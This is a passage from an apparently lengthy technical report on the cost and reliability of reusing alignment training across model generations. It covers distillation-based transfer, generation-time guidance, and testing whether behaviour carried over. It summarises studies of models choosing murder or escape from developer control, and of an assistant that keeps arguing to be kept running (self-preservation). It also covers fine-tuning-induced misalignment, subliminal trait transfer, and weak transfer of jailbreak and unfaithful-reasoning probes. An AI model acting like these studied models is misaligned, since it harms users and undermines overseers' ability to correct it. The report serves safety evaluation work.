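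Direct-OPD's transfer was also cheaper, partly because it used fewer and shorter responses. Each step used 256 responses of at most 2,048 tokens, while Proxy OPD used 2,048 responses of up to 16,384. The difference in transfer cost has much less effect on the break-even number. Even if Proxy OPD's transfers were free, the number of targets needed to recover the cost of the longer source run would only fall from four to three.

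The cost of a transfer probably depends mostly on the target's size and the length of its responses, because the target generates them. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a related method that scores each response with three frozen models. A step took 1,043 seconds, compared with 868 for ordinary distillation with one frozen model, so the two extra models added only 20% to the step time.

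*Waypoint-OPD* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separately reports how much compute Direct-OPD used. Transferring mathematics training from a 4-billion- to an 8-billion-parameter model took 66.8 GPU-hours on H20 chips, excluding evaluation. The run lasted 100 steps, with responses of up to 16,384 tokens. The paper's own variant also runs a checkpoint from the middle of the source's training over each response, and gives less weight to changes that the second half of training reversed. It took slightly less compute, 64.3 GPU-hours, probably because the target model's responses were shorter.

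### Four hours against a week

Feng and colleagues also report that their transfer raised the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's mathematics score by 10 points in about 4 hours on eight A100s. They say Polaris, a reinforcement learning recipe, achieved a comparable gain by training the same model directly, which took at least a week on 32 A100s. The transfer used about 32 GPU-hours, while direct training used at least 5,376, roughly 168 times as many.

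A week is plausible for the direct run. An, Xie and colleagues, who developed Polaris, report that training a 4-billion-parameter model took 10 days on 32 H800s, a newer chip.

But the 4 hours exclude the training of the source model, JustRL-1.5B, which another team had already released. He, Qu and colleagues (2025) report in *JustRL* that this training took about 15 days on 32 A800s, a close relative of the A100, or about 11,500 GPU-hours. With that training included, reuse for one target takes more than twice as much GPU time as a week of direct training. Reuse would break even at three targets if direct training took exactly a week, and at two if it took eight days.

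The 4-hour figure still applies to a developer who already has the source model. Feng and colleagues could download JustRL-1.5B and used it for three targets. A company that sells a small model alongside its large one would have trained the small model anyway. A developer who has to train a source model just for reuse should include the full cost.

### Costs these calculations leave out

Tuning the KL penalty could cancel the savings from reuse. Fu and colleagues tried seven strengths for transfers from the 4-billion-parameter source, but their cost projection doesn't include this search. At 25.37 hours each, seven transfers would take about 178 hours, longer than training the target directly, so reuse would never save time if every target needed its own search. If one search is enough for all targets, the six extra runs raise the number of targets needed to break even from two to three with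 the shorter source run, and from four to five with the longer one.

A developer could reduce this cost by stopping the worst runs early or by reusing a setting across tasks, as Fu and colleagues did when they applied the strength they had chosen for mathematics to code and instruction following. Direct-OPD adjusts the penalty automatically, which may also help. Direct training needs tuning too, and the projection leaves out that cost as well.

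N should count only targets that benefit from the change, because some transfers fail altogether. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation*, applied changes from pairs of Qwen3 models to several targets. Qwen3 targets gained between 10 and 28 points on mathematics, while targets from the older Qwen2.5 generation changed by between −2.5 and +2.7. Transfer from an old generation to a new one, which developers usually need, worked much better. Two pairs with Qwen2.5 starting models improved Qwen3-8B by 25 and 32 points.

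Suppose a share *p* of transfers succeed, and the developer trains the remaining targets directly after the transfer fails. The break-even number becomes

T_explore / (*p* × T_RL − T_transfer), rounded up.

If we use Proxy OPD's times and assume that half of the transfers fail, reuse saves money with four or more target models for the shorter source run, and with nine or more for the longer one.

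The same formula applies when the target needs reinforcement learning anyway, for example to learn new skills. In that case, *p* is the share of the direct run that the transfer makes unnecessary. With Proxy OPD's times, a transfer has to replace more than 15% of the run to save anything, even if the source model is free.

This limits what reuse can save on alignment training. In the earlier example of a mixed run, prompts that train behaviour in short conversations accounted for 1.4% of the rollout tokens. If transfer cut the cost of that part by 85%, the whole run would cost only about 1.2% less. If behavioural training needed long agentic rollouts and made up 10% of the tokens, the same cut would save 8.5%.

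Evaluation can also be expensive compared with a short transfer. Feng and colleagues tested models with 32 attempts at each of 60 AIME problems, allowing up to about 32,000 tokens per attempt. One such test generates up to 61 million tokens, while the entire 300-step transfer generates at most 157 million. Developers also have to evaluate directly trained models, so only the extra tests a transfer requires should count as a cost of reuse.

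Transfer needs prompts but no correct answers or human labels, because the source pair provides the scores. This could save a lot of money if the developer no longer has the old answers or never had them, as with a source model that someone else released. A developer who still has the old prompts and graders can reuse them for direct training, so transfer saves them no human data.

Estimates of these costs based on the speed of individual GPUs will probably be too low. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) estimates the cost of a JustRL training step this way and describes the result as a lower bound. The estimate leaves out communication between GPUs, copying updated weights to the software that generates rollouts, reward scoring, validation and saving checkpoints.

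### Targets 10 or 100 times larger than the source

In the timed experiments above, the target was at most about five times larger than the source. Transfer across a much larger gap seems possible. HKUNLP's *Polaris V2* describes exploring new training methods on a 4-billion-parameter model, and reports that a small expert model improved models with 235 billion parameters. But this result doesn't show how much such a transfer costs.

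The following table uses hypothetical costs. It assumes that training cost is proportional to model size, that a transfer always costs 15% as much as training the target directly, and that the transfer works equally well at every size. One unit is the cost of training the source for as many steps as training the target directly would take.

| Target size relative to source | Direct training | Reuse, same number of source steps | Reuse, three times as many source steps |
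|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| 10 times | 10 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 100 times | 100 | 16 | 18 |

When the target is much larger than the source, reuse saves money from the first model, even if the source needs three times as many steps. When the target is 100 times larger, the source run adds little to the total cost, so the overall saving approaches the 85% saved on each transfer.

The assumption about cost matters most at intermediate sizes. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, training time only doubled when model size increased almost fivefold. If that pattern continued, training a target 10 times larger than the source would cost about 2.8 units. A source run with three times as many steps would cost 3 units before any transfer, so reuse would lose money on the first target. Costs should become closer to proportional to model size for very large models, because arithmetic and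 memory traffic take up more of each step, but the published times don't show at what size this happens.

In the example run, training the 800-billion-parameter model directly would cost about $150,000. On the table's assumptions, an 8-billion-parameter source would cost $1,500 to $4,500 and the transfer about $23,000, saving over $120,000. But trying seven penalty strengths on the large model would cost about $160,000, more than training it directly. So the saving depends on finding the right penalty strength within a few attempts, and developers have little evidence about how to do this when the target model is a hundred times larger than the source.

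The formula also assumes that transfer works as well as direct training, which is optimistic because smaller source models usually gave worse results in the experiments. If transfer achieves only part of what direct training would, the developer gets a cheaper but worse model, and the formula compares the costs of two models that differ in quality.

### Paying for guidance with every token

Guiding a large model with a pair of small models during generation avoids training the large model, but each token takes more computation to generate. Suppose a developer guides a 70-billion-parameter model with two 7-billion-parameter models instead of training it on the example run's 3.3 billion rollout tokens. By the 10N estimate, training the large model directly would take 2.3 × 10²¹ operations. Training a small model the same way takes a tenth of that, so guidance initially saves about 2.06 × 10²¹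 operations.

Each generated token then has to pass through two additional 7-billion-parameter models, which takes 2 × 2 × 7 billion = 28 billion operations. The extra cost cancels the saving after

2.06 × 10²¹ / 2.8 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 74 billion tokens.

A service with a million users who each receive 10,000 tokens a day would reach this limit in about a week. If the small pair already exists, the limit rises to 82 billion tokens, which adds less than a day.

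The real limit is probably lower, because GPUs are inefficient at generating text. At the speeds in the earlier example (2% of peak for generation and 30% for everything else), the saving lasts for only about 19 billion tokens. Serving many users at once would improve efficiency, and running the three models one after another would reduce it.

The limit also depends on the ratio between the models' sizes. If we count only operations, a dense 800-billion-parameter model guided by an 8-billion-parameter pair could generate about 810 billion tokens before using up the saving. A mixture-of-experts model of the same total size, with 40 billion active parameters, could generate only about 33 billion.

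Transferring the change into the weights is therefore probably cheaper than guidance for a heavily used model. If a transfer to the 70-billion-parameter model took 15% as many operations as direct training, it would cost less than guidance after about 12 billion tokens.

Guidance could still help a developer choose a penalty strength. A penalty of λ corresponds to guidance with strength 1/λ, so the developer could use guidance to try several strengths on a few thousand prompts, then run the transfer only with the best one. None of these studies tested this shortcut, and it could be misleading because the target's responses change during training.

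## Checking that the intended behaviour carried over

Saving money on a transfer is only useful if the new model behaves as intended, and most published experiments are weak evidence about whether it does. The table lists what the main studies of each method measured and the largest target model in each kind of test.

| Method | Abilities | Behaviour | Largest target (abilities / behaviour) |
|---|---|---|---|
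| Training data made from written rules | Science | Harmlessness (blackmail, sabotage and similar acts by agents) | 32 billion / 32 billion, plus Claude models of undisclosed size |
| Recipes found on small models | Instruction following | Honesty (sycophancy, deception), reward hacking | 4.7 times the original model for both |
| Adding a weight change | Mathematics, science, instruction following | Harmlessness (toxic wording) | 70 billion / 13 billion |
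| Guidance during generation | Mathematics, code, instruction following | Helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty (mostly TruthfulQA) | 70 billion for both |
| Log-ratio from reinforcement learning (Direct-OPD, Proxy OPD) | Mathematics, code, instruction following | None | 8 billion / none |
| Log-ratio from preference training | Instruction following | Helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty (TruthfulQA) | 8 billion for both |

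Direct-OPD and Proxy OPD have the most detailed cost measurements but no tests of refusals or honesty. Where researchers did test behaviour, they mostly used short exchanges. Only the studies of written rules and recipes put models in longer situations where they could deceive someone or cause harm. With those methods, the developer still has to train each new model.

### Why better mathematics is weak evidence of better behaviour

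A mathematics score depends on whether the model finds the right answer, but honesty also depends on what the model does with that answer. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a set of percentage questions and contradicts a mistaken user in half of the cases where it knows the answer, so it corrects the user 30% of the time. If a transfer raises its ability to 90% and changes nothing else, it will correct the user 45% of the time. A test that only counted corrections would show a large improvement in honesty, although the model is no more willing to contradict people than before.

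Behaviour can also get worse while abilities stay the same. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen3.6-27B on claims that contradicted its beliefs about Brexit or Germany's Cannabis Act. This made the model misaligned, but its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, stayed within about one point of the original. Instruction following fell by five to eight points compared with a version trained on true claims. On a standard test of harmful requests, the misaligned Brexit model was the most harmful of the three versions trained on that subject, while the misaligned Cannabis Act model was the least harmful of its three. A developer who relied on that test would have caught the misalignment in the Brexit model but missed it in the Cannabis Act model.

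In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) also found that harmless fine-tuning can make a model worse at judging which information is appropriate to share in a given context. The internal features supporting this judgement were much more fragile than those the model needed for its tasks.

A model that has lost abilities can also be mistaken for a misaligned one. For example, it may repeat a falsehood because it has lost the correct information. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) therefore measures abilities alongside behaviour and flags any fine-tuned model whose ability score falls more than five percentage points below its base model's. In its main comparison, the models trained on data that induces misalignment lost 1.4 points on average and the controls gained 0.1, so lost ability probably wasn't the main cause of their apparent misalignment.

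### Faults that come from the source model

A target model can pick up a source model's faults from data that looks harmless. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a trait, such as a liking for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on these lists also came to like owls. The trait carried over when the two models started from the same weights, but mostly failed to when they came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if the models share starting weights, a single small enough step of training the second to imitate the first's outputs can't move its weights away from the first's, whatever the outputs are about.

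Developers are therefore most exposed to this when they keep the same base model and have the old release write training data for the next one. A new base model that started from different random values should be much less exposed.

Filtering harmful actions out of training data may not prevent misalignment. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes training models on synthetic records of agents at work, written by another model that was told to include harmful actions. Removing those actions did not remove the misalignment. When the instructions didn't ask for harmful actions, the amount of misalignment still depended on which model had written the records. The paper leaves open whether the tendency is passed on through word choice or the order in which the agents use their tools.

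Log-ratio methods can pass on faults without any hidden signal, because they also reward any flattery the source learned. A developer can look for inherited faults by giving the same prompts to the source, the target before transfer and the target after transfer. If the target fails only after transfer, and on prompts where the source also fails, the fault probably came from the source.

### Text and tasks the old training did not cover

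The source's scores can be wrong on text that it would never write, as when Qwen3-4B gave high scores to another model's endless repetition. In mathematics, this failure eventually shows up as lower accuracy. But a dishonest reply can be fluent and polite, so a developer training for honesty may see nothing unusual in the averages. Reading the responses that earned the highest rewards would help, especially those from late in training, when the target has moved furthest from its starting point.

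Reusing old responses causes a related problem, since the target model then trains on text it would not have written. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested this by having either GPT-4.1 or Qwen3.5-4B rewrite the same responses, then training Qwen3.5-4B on each version. GPT-4.1's rewrites taught the intended trait more strongly but lowered the model's score more on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. Rewrites by Claude Sonnet 5 also lowered the score, while rewrites by Qwen3.6-27B preserved it about as well as the model's own. For preserving the score, similarity to the target's own writing seems to matter more than the writer's ability. A developer's previous model might write enough like its next one to avoid this damage, but that would need testing.

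A new model may also have abilities that the old training never covered, as when Anthropic's chat-based harmlessness data stopped being enough for agents. Old tests may not reveal such a gap. In the experiments on filtered agent records, all the fine-tuned models got worse by similar amounts on four standard tests of dangerous knowledge, gender bias, toxicity and truthfulness, but they differed clearly in how often they misbehaved as agents.

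### Later training that erases the behaviour

Developers often continue training after the alignment stage, which can undo a successful transfer. De la Fuente and Conmy took two versions of Qwen3-32B that Li and colleagues had released. One had only been fine-tuned to follow a written specification, and the other had first been midtrained on documents about that specification. De la Fuente and Conmy then trained both on a harmless dataset of generic instructions and Qwen's own answers.

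De la Fuente and Conmy measured how often each model chose murder or escape from its developer's control in test scenarios. At the worst point, the version without midtraining had lost 88% of its improvement over the original model, and the midtrained version had lost 39%. If alignment training had cut the rate of harmful choices from 60% to 10%, these losses would raise it to 54% without midtraining and about 30% with it. During the extra training, GPQA scores recovered from the damage done by alignment fine-tuning, so a developer who tracked only abilities would have thought the training was going well. Each result comes from a single run, and the study tested only supervised fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning could have a different effect.

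The order of training made a large difference. With Qwen's own answers to generic instructions mixed into the alignment data from the start, the model kept its good behaviour and recovered most of the lost GPQA score. Adding the same kind of data after alignment training restored the score but eroded the behaviour.

Refusals may be easier to restore. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes training several aligned models further on 60,000 examples of educational text about chemistry. The success rate of a set of jailbreaks rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Adding 3,000 examples from the original safety data kept it at about 2%. This form of reuse requires little data, but the models had already trained on those examples, and a new base model would be seeing them for the first time.

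In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) identified a small set of directions in the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that are associated with refusal, then fine-tuned the model on ten harmful examples. As the model stopped refusing, harmful requests activated these directions less and less, and the directions themselves shifted. Penalising changes along them during fine-tuning kept attack success rates close to the original model's. The drift measurements used deliberately harmful examples, so they are weaker evidence about how ordinary training erodes refusals. But they suggest that a tool built around the old directions could become inaccurate even without a new base model.

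### Reusing probes and detectors

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to detect something, such as a jailbreak attempt. Training one normally takes labelled examples, so a developer would save work by moving old probes to the new model. The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

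Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, moved probes from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model to other models. They ran the same unlabelled texts through both models and fitted a linear map *M* from the new model's activity to the parts of the old model's activity that the probes use. If *w* is an old probe's set of weights and *h*_new(*x*) is the new model's activity on text *x*, the transferred score is

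*w* · *M h*_new(*x*).

The probes transferred well within the Qwen2.5 family. The jailbreak probe scored 0.97 on the model it was trained on and 0.93 on the 14-billion-parameter version. On Mistral 7B, from another developer, it scored only 0.67, although the toxicity probe still reached 0.93. Transfer also reduced the need for new labels. On a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the transferred toxicity probe scored 0.95 without any new labels, while a new probe trained on 500 labels scored 0.90.

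The text used to fit the map matters a great deal. This table gives the AUROC of three probes after transfer from the 7-billion-parameter model to the 3-billion-parameter model.

| Text used to fit the map | Toxicity | Jailbreaks | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| Conversations from a safety dataset | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| All available text | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

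When the map was trained on film reviews, the two safety probes performed close to chance, while the sentiment probe worked almost perfectly. Lee and Kondor explain that film reviews don't trigger the activity that the safety probes depend on, so the map can't learn where to find it in the new model. A developer who checked the transfer only on sentiment would wrongly conclude that the safety probes worked too.

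The good results have limits. Almost all the jailbreak examples shared a small, distinctive vocabulary, and removing texts with the 50 most indicative words left no jailbreak examples to test on. The probes detect properties of text, such as toxicity, whereas a probe for deception would have to detect something about the model's own conduct. Lee and Kondor say transferred monitors need further validation before anyone relies on them.

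Detecting unfaithful reasoning, where the steps a model writes out don't reflect how it actually reached its answer, is closer to what a developer would want. In *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on models' internal activity and tested it on other models. A detector trained on Mistral scored 0.65 on Llama 3, compared with 0.78 for one trained on Llama 3 itself. The overall average fell from 0.76 to 0.58 after transfer, but it includes Claude 3 and GPT-4o, whose internal activity isn't publicly available. Among the six open models, the average after transfer was 0.60, which is too low to be much use. Training the detector on four models raised the transfer score to 0.65. Another comparison in the paper shows a smaller drop, from 0.75 to 0.68.

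By Mohammad and colleagues' own figures, random differences between training runs account for about 30% of the instability in five of the six detectors they tested, and changes in the data or model account for the rest. Their claim that random differences cause over 80% of the instability holds for only the other detector. A developer could reduce the random part by averaging several detectors, but most of the problem would remain, so the developer should expect to recalibrate a detector on labelled examples from the new model.

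### A test procedure

A developer could check a transfer as follows:

1. List the behaviours that matter and set aside tests for each, before choosing a penalty strength or any other setting.
2. Run the tests on the source model, the new base model, the target just before transfer and the transferred model. Where affordable, include a target trained directly.
3. Run ability tests on the same models. For honesty, count only the questions that a model answers correctly when nobody suggests a wrong answer.
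4. Audit each model over several turns, including tasks in which it uses tools.
5. Finish the rest of the planned training, then repeat the tests.

Comparing the target model before and after transfer shows what the transfer changed. Any remaining gap between the target and the directly trained model shows what the transfer failed to do. On the honesty measure in step 3, the hypothetical model from earlier scores 50% both before and after its mathematics improves, as it should.

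A directly trained control requires the kind of training run that the transfer was meant to avoid. Based on Proxy OPD's measured times, also training one target directly would raise the break-even number of targets from two to three for the shorter source run, and from four to five for the longer one. A developer making several sizes of model could train a control for only the smallest. This would catch a method that fails at every size, but not one that fails only on the largest model.

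Results should stay separate for each kind of behaviour, because an overall average could hide a serious decline in one area, like the one in instruction following under Proxy OPD's combined training. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured changes in 121 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and 92 of Gemma 3 12B. Many kinds of behaviour became riskier on average, but copyright handling improved in both families, and the size of the changes varied widely between models.

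De la Fuente and Conmy's test of self-preservation is a useful template for the multi-turn audit. It used the same 36 scenarios about shutdown or replacement for every model. An auditor model talked to the tested model for up to eight turns, and a separate model scored the conversation from 1 to 10. In one scenario, a university help-desk assistant was supposed to write a short note about an account migration. The user repeatedly asked for just the note, but the assistant kept recommending that the university keep it running through the migration, and it scored 8. A one-reply test could not have shown this persistence.

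Small tests can miss important changes, however. If a transfer raises the rate of harmful compliance from 5% to 8%, a developer needs about 1,050 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. The test of harmful requests in *Knowingly Wrong* has 313 prompts. If a model passes all 36 scenarios of an audit, its true failure rate on similar scenarios could still be as high as 8%.

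### How much assurance direct training gives

Matching a directly trained model is a limited standard, because outside reviewers can't yet confirm that such models are safe either. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

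They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that the company withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and more access might have made them either more or less worried. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

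Developers usually transfer alignment training to a more capable model. If limited capabilities are the main reason to think the old model is safe, that reason is weaker for the new model, even if the two behave identically on every test.

### Whether each generation needs new checks

Developers already reuse some of their safety arguments. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic intended its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to apply to future models too, within a specified scope. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses experience with earlier models as evidence that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the new ones. This is reasonable when the models share most of their training, because several generations with no sign of a problem are some evidence about the next.

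The same report lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Experience with smaller models can't rule that out. Anthropic has also written new assessments, and in March METR (2026) reviewed a separate one for Claude Opus 4.6.

The experiments on fine-tuning and probes are a reason to run the checks again for each generation. Harmless training can change behaviour in ways that vary between models, and a probe that works on one model can be nearly useless on another. Reward models and recipes need similar retesting. A developer can still reuse much of the work behind the checks, including the scenarios, labelled examples, grading instructions and software. Some of these will need updating for a stronger model, which may be better at recognising a test.

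Rerunning short tests takes little compute. Testing five models on 1,050 prompts, with 1,000-token responses, generates about 5 million tokens, less than 0.2% of the 3.3 billion in the example training run. Audits of long agentic tasks take more, and people still have to read some of the transcripts. Developers also have to write scenarios from scratch for anything the new model can do that the old one couldn't.
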